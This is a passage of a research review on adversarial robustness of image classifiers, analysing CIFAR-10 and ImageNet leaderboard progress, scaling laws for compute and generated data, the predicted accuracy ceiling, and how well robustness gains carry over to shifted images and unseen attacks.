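| More weight decay | 3.5 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

ImageNet has 26 times as many training photographs as CIFAR-10, which probably explains why a further tenfold increase raises robust accuracy less. The larger dataset doesn't prevent robust overfitting, as Rice and colleagues showed in their ImageNet run. On ImageNet, heavy augmentation seems to serve the purpose that early stopping, weight averaging and added images serve on CIFAR-10. The weight-decay row is the least comparable between the two datasets, because the ImageNet runs used AdamW, which applies weight decay differently from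 the SGD used for CIFAR-10.

Singh and colleagues' networks allow a rough breakdown of the gain made without extra images. Robust accuracy rose 19.2 points, from 37.1% for a ConvNeXt-T with the starting recipe to 56.28% for their best ConvNeXt-B. Pre-training, augmentation, longer training and a third attack step account for 12.2 of those points, the convolutional stem for 0.9 and the larger network for 6.1. The recipe added about as much as it did on CIFAR-10, where it added 10 to 14 points, but network size contributed two or three times as much as it did there. Generated images, the largest source of recent CIFAR-10 gains, contributed nothing.

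## Where the curves flattened and what limits them

By the time the 71.0% ImageNet network appeared, researchers working on CIFAR-10 had been adding training images and computation for years, and each addition raised robust accuracy less than the one before. The CIFAR-10 record rose in steps, with flat stretches in between. The table gives the record's rise in each year and the number of CIFAR-10 entries dated to that year in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench.

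| Year | New entries | Rise in the record (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 18 | 15.49 |
| 2020 | 25 | 6.35 |
| 2021 | 23 | 0.70 |
| 2022 | 17 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 4.49 |
| 2024 | 10 | 2.64 |
| 2025 to April 2026 | 0 | 0 |

The curve stayed flat in 2021 and 2022 even though 40 entries date from those two years. The best network trained without real outside images still improved, from 57.20% in late 2020 to 66.11% in 2021, so networks trained with generated images nearly matched those trained with photographs from Tiny Images. The jump in 2023 took only four entries and came with a better diffusion model.

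The halt since 2024 is harder to interpret. The leaderboard has no entries from 2025 or 2026, so it doesn't show whether better networks exist.

### Results outside the leaderboard

At least one network, the large vision transformer that Juntao Wu and colleagues trained in 2025, is better. It scored 74.97%, which is 1.26 points above the record.

Smaller gains have continued in 2026. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to imitate the internal features of a diffusion model, which raised robust accuracy by 2.44 points on a WRN-34-10 without generated images. On a WRN-28-10, their method added 0.74 points with one million generated images and 0.55 with 20 million. With 50 million, it raised a mid-sized transformer from 71.31% to 72.03%. These gains are larger than the variation between their runs, and clean accuracy also rose. But like most other techniques, this one helps least where images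 are plentiful.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Kai Wang, 2026) reports 76.4%, which is probably too high. Wang froze the 73.71% network and replaced its last layer with one that picks the class whose representative point lies closest to the image's internal features. The new layer computes part of each representative point from the other images in the same test batch. Wang acknowledges that this design masks gradients and makes the output change abruptly, and therefore attacked smoother stand-ins for the network and then ran Square Attack. The original network scored 74.1% under this protocol, so the claimed gain is 2.3 points. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

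MeanSparse, another add-on to the same network, lost its gain once evaluators attacked it properly, and the new layer could easily lose its gain too. The new layer also added 5.6 points to a weaker network whose other weights stayed fixed, a suspiciously large gain for a change to one layer.

Excluding that figure, the best score rose by 2.64 points in 2024 and 1.26 in 2025. I therefore think submissions have dried up, while progress has slowed a lot but not stopped.

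### What 320 training runs showed about computation

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how long extra computation could keep raising the record. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of these settings:

- four network sizes, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16
- the plain loss or TRADES
- ReLU or GELU as the activation function
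- 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps in training
- 100 epochs without weight averaging, or 400 epochs with it
- no generated images, or one million

This took more than 10,000 GPU hours. They then sorted the runs into 19 bands by the number of arithmetic operations in training, took the best AutoAttack score in each band, and fitted a power law:

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times (\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

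Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10 to the power 0.01, or 1.023, so a network at 60% would reach about 61.4%. The exponent is rounded, so the gain could be from 0.7 to 2.1 points. Electricity use grows almost in proportion to computation, so a gain of 1.4 points would take about nine times the electricity.

The fit is a poor guide to further progress. It implies that going from about 60% to 70.69% would take millions of times more computation, or tens of thousands of times more even with the most generous rounding. Wang and colleagues had already reached 70.69% in 2023 with the same size of network and only five times as many epochs. They used 50 million images from a better generator, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million older ones. The flat line therefore describes how much more computation helps when the images stay the same. Debenedetti and colleagues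 make a similar point, as they found much better returns in the runs with generated images and recommend more work on extra data.

Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing a leading result, the 63.58% that *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reports for a WRN-70-16 with one million generated images. They rebuilt the recipe from the paper and its code, checked it repeatedly, and got 59.92%. They concluded that such methods may depend on fragile details of the training setup.

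I think that conclusion is a little too strong, because a second recipe did reach that level. RobustBench lists a WRN-70-16 at 63.35% from a different paper, published in 2022, that also used one million generated images. Still, an unexplained loss of 3.66 points is larger than most gains from new loss functions, and it's a good reason to distrust comparisons between papers.

Model size seems to help more against milder disturbances. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in parameters goes with a fall of about 13 points in average attack success. But that average covers disturbances such as random perturbations, masks and corrupted images, so the result has little bearing on worst-case changes within 8/255.

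### A formula with network size, images and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues varied the number and quality of the images as well. With the constants they fitted, their formula for the loss under attack reads

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the last term the floor that scaling cannot remove. They fitted the constants in two stages. First they trained eight network sizes on five amounts of images from their best generator, and these 40 runs fixed everything except the two exponents on FID. Then they held those values and fitted the two remaining exponents on images from three versions of EDM. The finished formula also matched the losses on two sets of images that they had kept out of the fitting.

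Poor images raise the floor. They also leave less to gain from adding more images of the same quality, which is why the exponent of −0.28 makes the image term smaller when the images are worse.

L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. To convert it into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their runs:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The line fits closely (R² of 0.98), but it gives accuracy under PGD, which is about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula fits poorly for the worst images, which have an FID of 35.54. The fit also excludes runs that trained small networks on very many good images, because those networks had too little capacity to benefit.

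### Smaller networks, more images

A training run takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. The constant is large partly because of the attack, whose ten steps take as much compute as about 20 forward passes through the network. The unmodified image takes one more pass, and the loss and weight update take the equivalent of about six, for a total of about 27.

For a fixed budget, increasing N therefore means reducing D in proportion. The 2023 network of Wang and colleagues had 267 million parameters and processed 100 million images. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters could process about 340 million. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of this size at that budget and got 71.59% robust accuracy, against 70.69% for the larger one. All three formulas they tried implied that the 2023 network was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues also matched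 its robustness with 20% less computation.

The optimum for network size is fairly flat. By one estimate, halving a network from its ideal size and training it longer to compensate takes only about 10% more computation. This is useful to anyone who has to run the classifier afterwards, because a smaller network needs less computation for each input.

Their record model was a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters. To draw 500 million training images from a pool of 300 million, the program went through two of the three generators' sets about one and a half times and the third about twice, or slightly less because one training image in eight was a real photograph. If the 500 million include the photographs, the network trained on each of the 50,000 real photographs about 1,250 times.

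### What the next point would cost

The record run makes a convenient starting point for an estimate. I take N as 366 million, D as 500 million and FID as 1.65, the value for the best of the three generators. The three terms of the formula are then:

- 0.059 for network size
- 0.075 for the number of images
- 0.561 for the floor

They add up to 0.695, for which the linear fit predicts 73.6% accuracy under PGD. The network actually scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, so the fit underestimates its robustness by about a point here.

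One more point of accuracy requires the loss to fall by 0.01/0.7496, or 0.0133. Only the first two terms can shrink, so their sum has to fall from 0.134 to 0.121. Making the network and the number of images each 56% larger achieves this. Computation grows by a factor of 1.56 squared, or about 2.4, from 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to 3.5 × 10²¹. Two points would take about 7 times the computation of the record run, three points about 21 times, and five points about 350 times.

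This is a lot of compute for a benchmark of tiny pictures but not for the AI industry. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training Llama 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, took six operations per parameter per token, or about 4 × 10²² in total. The record run used about 4% as much, and the next point would take about 9%. A large company could afford the compute for several more points now. Nobody has done this, so I think waning interest in CIFAR-10 explains at least part of the halt on the leaderboard.

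The estimate also assumes that the network is another WideResNet. The transformer with 74.97% processed about 500 million images, as many as the record network, and has fewer parameters. A better architecture can evidently move the whole curve, which a formula fitted to WideResNets can't predict.

### The predicted ceiling

If the network and the data set both grow without limit, the loss falls to a floor. With perfect images (an FID of 0), that floor is 0.48, which converts to an accuracy of 89.8%. The claim that robustness on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% comes from this figure. With the best images Bartoldson and colleagues had, the same calculation gives a limit of about 84%.

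I would treat the 90% as a rough guess. Their best network scores below 74%, so the formula extrapolates far beyond the measurements. A second formula, fitted to more of the same runs and better at handling poor images, puts the floor at 0.52, or 86.8%. Extrapolating to an FID of 0 is also strange, since a generator could reach it just by memorising its training photographs.

They further estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. This estimate is fragile because it depends almost entirely on the exact figure used for human performance. By their own constants, 10³⁰ operations with perfect images give 88.7%, about a point below the ceiling, where each further gain takes steeply more compute. A target one point lower would take about 300 times fewer operations, and 85%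 would take only about 3 × 10²⁴. The broader conclusion, that nobody will get from 74% to the high eighties by scaling up the current recipe, holds under any reasonable change in the constants.

### Attacked images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that robust accuracy has a ceiling below 100% because some attacked images no longer match their labels. AutoAttack had fooled their record-setting network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified each of these attacked images and marked their confidence as low or high, and GPT-4 did the same from a written prompt. The three people then classified the unmodified versions.

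On average, the human labellers got about 64% of the attacked images right, and GPT-4 got 44% right. An image counted as valid if at least two of its four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a different animal or vehicle. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

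To get a figure for the whole test set, they assumed that the people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly. This gives an average human accuracy of 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Dropping the 727 invalid images would raise the record network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

The existence of invalid images seems hard to dispute, and the examples in the paper are convincing. The numbers are much weaker:

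- Three people from the team that ran the study are a very small and unrepresentative sample, as the researchers acknowledge.
- Some of the human errors have nothing to do with the attack. The people's accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the clean versions, which puts the clean figure somewhere between 85% and 89%. They therefore got 11 to 15% of these images wrong without any attack, which accounts for three or four of the 9.54 points of human error.
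- The attack targeted the network. An attack aimed at human vision would presumably fool people more often, so 90.46% is no measure of how robust people are. The researchers say this too.
- Every invalid image is one that the record network got wrong, so removing them can only raise its score. A different network would produce a different set of invalid images.

The match between 90.46% and 89.8% could be an accident, so I don't put much weight on it. One number describes people looking at pictures that an attacker made for a particular network, and the other describes an infinitely large network facing attacks on itself.

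Invalid images may also affect training. In one example, the ordinary ten-step training attack turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, while the label was still "horse". The paper presents this as a preliminary finding and doesn't measure how common it is. If it is common, part of the floor comes from teaching the network wrong answers, and a smaller or smarter training attack might lower it.

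The proposal to drop invalid images has not changed the main benchmark. RobustBench still listed the network at 73.71% in April 2026.

### What certified networks suggest about the limit

Attack scores can't separate a network that lacks robustness from one that lacks data, but work on certified networks gives some independent evidence. Most of it concerns 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never move further than their input does. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this yields a proof of robustness from a single pass through the network:

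$$\text{certified radius} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.5, no change to the input with a Euclidean (ℓ2) length below 0.28 can alter the answer. The usual test radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. The main leaderboard allows a far stronger attacker, whose changes can reach a Euclidean length of 1.74.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured their certified accuracy. When they halved the number of images, they doubled the number of epochs to keep the total computation the same. Each doubling of the images added about five points. More computation on a fixed set of images helped much less, and the curves flattened.

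Prach and Lampert attribute the limit on certified accuracy to the amount of training data rather than the size of the networks. After 3,000 epochs without augmentation, one network was certifiably correct on almost every training image, even at a radius of 1, but did far worse on test images. They add that larger networks should help once there is much more data.

Bartoldson and colleagues also found that earlier teams had used too few images for the size of their networks, but the size of the effect is very different. At the 2024 record, the fitted formula predicts a gain of about 0.8 points from doubling the images and 0.7 from doubling the network. Some of the difference must come from the starting point, since Prach and Lampert were doubling from a few thousand real photographs, while the record network already had hundreds of millions of generated images.

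They also prove that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning. In their construction, each example has many large features and one tiny one. The sign of the tiny feature always gives the class, so an ordinary learner succeeds immediately, but an attacker can erase it. The large features also determine the class, but through a random-looking rule that a learner can discover only by seeing nearly every combination of them. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows exponentially with the number of features, whereas in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues it grows roughly as the square root. The construction is a deliberate worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how much data photographs would require.

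Much of what helps a network classify new CIFAR-10 images is in faint patterns, which are the ones an attacker can most easily wipe out. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much each varies across the data set. An ordinary network trained without the first 512 components, which hold about 98% of the variation, still classified about 85% of test images correctly. An ordinary network trained on only the first 16, which hold about 72% of the variation, fitted the training set almost perfectly but classified only 43% of test images correctly.

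## Whether the gains hold beyond the benchmark's own test

The CIFAR-10 test images come from the same collection as the training images, and the leaderboard's attack uses the same radius that most entries trained against. A deployed classifier will face other images and perhaps other attacks. Leaderboard networks tested under such conditions usually kept their ranking but lost part of their gains. About 70% of the gain since 2019 carried over to new images, and about half carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

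### The same attack on different images

Croce and colleagues tested the networks on three variants of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10-C adds artificial noise, blur, weather effects and compression to the test images. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set that imitates the original, and CINIC-10 takes images of the ten classes from a different source. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to classify more images correctly in all three sets, both before and after AutoAttack altered them.

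That analysis covered only 39 networks, all ResNets or WideResNets. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each dataset, they attacked images from four alternative image sets and images altered by 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. This takes 80 evaluations per network, so they replaced AutoAttack with MM5, which gives similar results about 32 times faster.

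Robust accuracy fell on shifted images by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 and 27 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, it fell by 30 points under fog, 32 under changed contrast, and 38 on CIFAR10-R, a set of artistic renditions. But a network's score on the original images predicted its score on the shifted ones well, and the relationship was nearly linear. The table gives results for six networks. The last column is the average over six attacks that the networks did not train against.

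| Network | Added images | Original test images (%) | Shifted images (%) | Unseen attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 (Zhang, TRADES) | none | 52.6 | 31.6 | 26.5 |
| WRN-28-10 (Carmon) | photographs | 59.8 | 36.7 | 31.1 |
| WRN-70-16 (Rebuffi) | photographs | 66.7 | 42.6 | 33.6 |
| WRN-70-16 (*Improving Robustness using Generated Data*) | generated | 66.2 | 42.7 | 33.6 |
| WRN-28-10 (Wang) | generated | 67.3 | 42.3 | 35.2 |
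| WRN-70-16 (Wang) | generated | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |

From the first row to the last, robust accuracy rises by 18.1 points on the original images, 12.8 on the shifted ones and 9.3 under unseen attacks. Clean accuracy rises by 9.5 points on the shifted images and 8.3 on the original ones.

Under distribution shift, the last network loses more robust accuracy than the first (26.3 points versus 21.0), mostly because it starts higher. Both keep a little over 60% of their original robust accuracy. Li and colleagues instead take the larger losses of more robust networks as evidence that returns diminish under shift.

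The third and fourth rows also suggest that generated images are no worse than photographs in this respect. The two networks are the same size and have nearly the same original score, and their other scores are practically identical.

A few networks did far worse than expected from their leaderboard scores. A WRN-28-10 trained with a method called HAT scored 60.9% on the original images but lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

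Comparisons with ordinary networks are less favourable. In their benchmark of 55 ImageNet networks, Liu and colleagues found a trade-off within each architecture between resisting attacks and coping with natural changes in the images. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) attributes part of the problem to adversarial training making networks rely more on cues such as the background, which often go with a class but are not part of the object. Adversarially trained ResNets did about as well as their clean accuracy predicted on corrupted ImageNet images, which keep the background cues. They did worse than predicted on ObjectNet, which changes backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

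These results don't contradict the straight-line trend, which holds among robust networks. Robust networks that rank higher on the leaderboard also do better on new images, but an ordinary network may still perform better under some natural changes.

Robust networks are also worse at detecting images that belong to none of their classes. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers, textures and CIFAR-100 images, using low confidence to flag images outside the networks' classes. This method was less reliable for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks than for an ordinary network. Extra training images can improve detection in ordinary training, but they brought no similar improvement in the robust networks. However, differences between classes shrank as robust accuracy rose.

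### Attacks absent from training

The six unseen attacks in the table include an ℓ∞ attack at 12/255 instead of 8/255 and an ℓ2 attack that limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5. The ℓ2 attack can change a single pixel value by half its full range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Two others limit the change by a perceptual distance, which compares images through the internal features of a trained network and tracks human judgments of similarity better than pixel differences do. The last two are StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly out of position, and ReColor, which replaces colours with similar ones.

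Li and colleagues found that robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks poorly predicts robustness to the other four attacks. The larger of Wang and colleagues' two networks, which was also trained on more generated images, leads the smaller by 3.4 points on the original test, 2.1 on shifted images and only 0.6 under unseen attacks.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so raw accuracy would be misleading. They therefore divided each network's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained specifically against the same attack:

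$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of the tested network}}{\text{accuracy of the specialised ResNet-18}}$$

A network that gets 30% where the specialist gets 60% therefore scores 50. The best defence averaged 67.76 over all attacks. It had trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, with extra real images. A WRN-28-10 from Rebuffi and colleagues came second with 65.44. It had trained only on ℓ2 attacks, with a million generated images.

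The worst-case results are far lower. No defence exceeded 3.3% accuracy on its worst attack, while random guessing would give 10%. Some of the attacks were very strong, such as ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1, about three times the usual radius. But the specialists faced the same strengths, so impossible attacks alone cannot explain the low scores. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist.

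Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with and without a million extra images from the DDPM diffusion model. The images raised both clean accuracy and the average score. For networks trained against perceptual attacks, they also raised the worst score under ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, perceptual and JPEG-based attacks. The worst score fell significantly under StAdv and ReColor, and it did not improve under an attack that stretches the image elastically.

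The losses under StAdv and ReColor are a reason for caution about added images, but they don't apply directly to the leaderboard, whose networks train against ℓ∞ attacks. In ResNet-18s trained that way, generated images raised the average score and left the worst score about the same. Among Li and colleagues' networks, the WRN-28-10 trained with generated images also beats the one trained on photographs by 4.1 points under unseen attacks.

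The results for network size conflicted more clearly with the leaderboard. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher average scores than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Dai and colleagues attribute this to larger networks overfitting to the attack they train on. But these were short runs without added images, and the largest leaderboard networks might behave differently.

Something similar happens when the training attack is a visible pattern. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, ResNet-50s trained on images covered by coloured geometric masks generalised to masks of other shapes but not of other colours.

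### The gap in clean accuracy

A robust classifier also needs high clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench networks with several references: the best and the median ordinary classifier on the results site Papers with Code, the best one available in each network's publication year, and an ordinary network of the same architecture. Only 90 networks had an exact architectural match, so Bunzel used a related architecture for another 94.

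The table shows how far the robust networks trail. The first three numeric columns cover the ten networks with the highest AutoAttack scores on each leaderboard, and the last covers all networks with a match.

| Leaderboard | Clean accuracy, top ten (%) | Behind the median ordinary model (points) | Behind the best ordinary model (points) | Behind the same architecture, all networks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
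| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.65 | 5.05 | 5.85 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 93.80 | 4.90 | 5.70 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 74.87 | 15.13 | 21.21 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 77.94 | 4.56 | 13.06 | 8.52 |

The ImageNet entries on Papers with Code go as low as 38.1%, so the 4.56-point gap to their median is a poor guide to what a good ordinary network would achieve. The best entry, at 91.0%, is evidently CoCa, which was pre-trained on billions of outside images, although this column is meant to exclude extra data. The gap to the best model therefore reflects both the accuracy lost to robustness and the benefit of more data.

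Comparing models with the same architecture removes most of this problem. An ordinary WRN-28-10 classifies 96.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The robust WRN-28-10 that Carmon and colleagues trained in 2019 scored 6.3 points lower, and the one that Wang and colleagues trained in 2023 scored 3.6 points lower. For this architecture, the gap in clean accuracy shrank by over 40% while robust accuracy rose.

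The yearly averages also improve, but less smoothly. On CIFAR-10, the average robust network trailed the best ordinary classifier of its time in clean accuracy by 14.9 points in 2020, 6.3 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024. On ImageNet, the gap shrank from 30.0 points in 2020 to 13.7 in 2024. These averages depend on which networks teams submitted, and CIFAR-10 had only four new entries in 2023. The record holders' clean accuracy rose more steadily, along with their robust accuracy, so the leaderboard gains did not come from giving up clean accuracy.

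### Whether robust networks see categories as people do

If a network resists small changes to an image because it has learned what objects look like, its categories should resemble human ones. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this on ImageNet with four robust classifiers: a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L.

The researchers searched for pictures on which two of these classifiers disagreed. They assigned each classifier a different class, such as lion or race car, and used an evolutionary search to adjust the input of the BigGAN generator until each classifier gave a high probability to its own class. The search needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not have interfered with it. Using a generator also kept the pictures looking like objects, whereas earlier experiments on pairs of robust networks had often produced unrecognisable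 ones. The final set had 1,008 pictures, covering all six pairs of classifiers and eight classes.

Sixty participants each judged 168 pictures, choosing between two classes and rating their confidence, and ten people saw each picture. On the pictures made to target it, each classifier matched individual human choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50% even on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer.

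The average over the four classifiers has to be 50%, because two classifiers disagree on every picture and the participant must side with one of them. It is more informative that no classifier stood out, since in a simulation, a classifier that matched human judgment reached 85.5% to 87.9% on the same pictures.

A fairer test used 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they matched individual participants 67.3% of the time, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. Across the 17 networks, neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under PGD was associated with better agreement with participants, though a sample this small could have revealed only a strong relationship.

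The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brings a network's categories closer to human ones. Earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which the paper cites, suggests that it does, since people tended to side with the adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. The newer study compared robust networks with more robust ones and found no sign that the added robustness brought their categories closer to human ones.

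### Real but narrow, or general?

The main evidence that the gains generalise is the linear relationship Li and colleagues found between robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images and on other images. On the other images, newer networks kept most of their lead over older ones in robust accuracy and all of their lead in clean accuracy. They should have lost their lead there if training had merely fitted them to the test images.

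The techniques that raised leaderboard scores improve robustness on shifted images only as much as the original score predicts, which suggests that the gains are narrow. Li and colleagues tested extra data, augmentation, better architectures and larger networks, and found little or no improvement beyond that prediction. For ImageNet, the trend linking the two scores implies that existing methods will reach at most 43% robust accuracy under shift.

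Some other training methods did rise above it. A WRN-34-20 from 2020, trained with hypersphere embedding, scores 53.8% on the original test and 46.2% under the unseen attacks, where it beats the 70.7% network by over ten points. Gradient masking could explain part of that result, because the unseen attacks are standard ones that nobody adapted to this network. If the figure holds under adaptive attacks, ranking networks by their score at 8/255 has hidden one of the better defences against other kinds of change.

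On balance, the evidence suggests that the gains are real but limited. They extend well to new photographs and partly to pixel changes that are larger or measured differently, but weakly and unpredictably to shifted pixels and altered colours. How much this matters depends on the attacker. Croce and colleagues note that small pixel changes are a realistic threat where someone can submit a digital image directly, as in evading a copyright filter, while attacks on cameras in the physical world usually look different.
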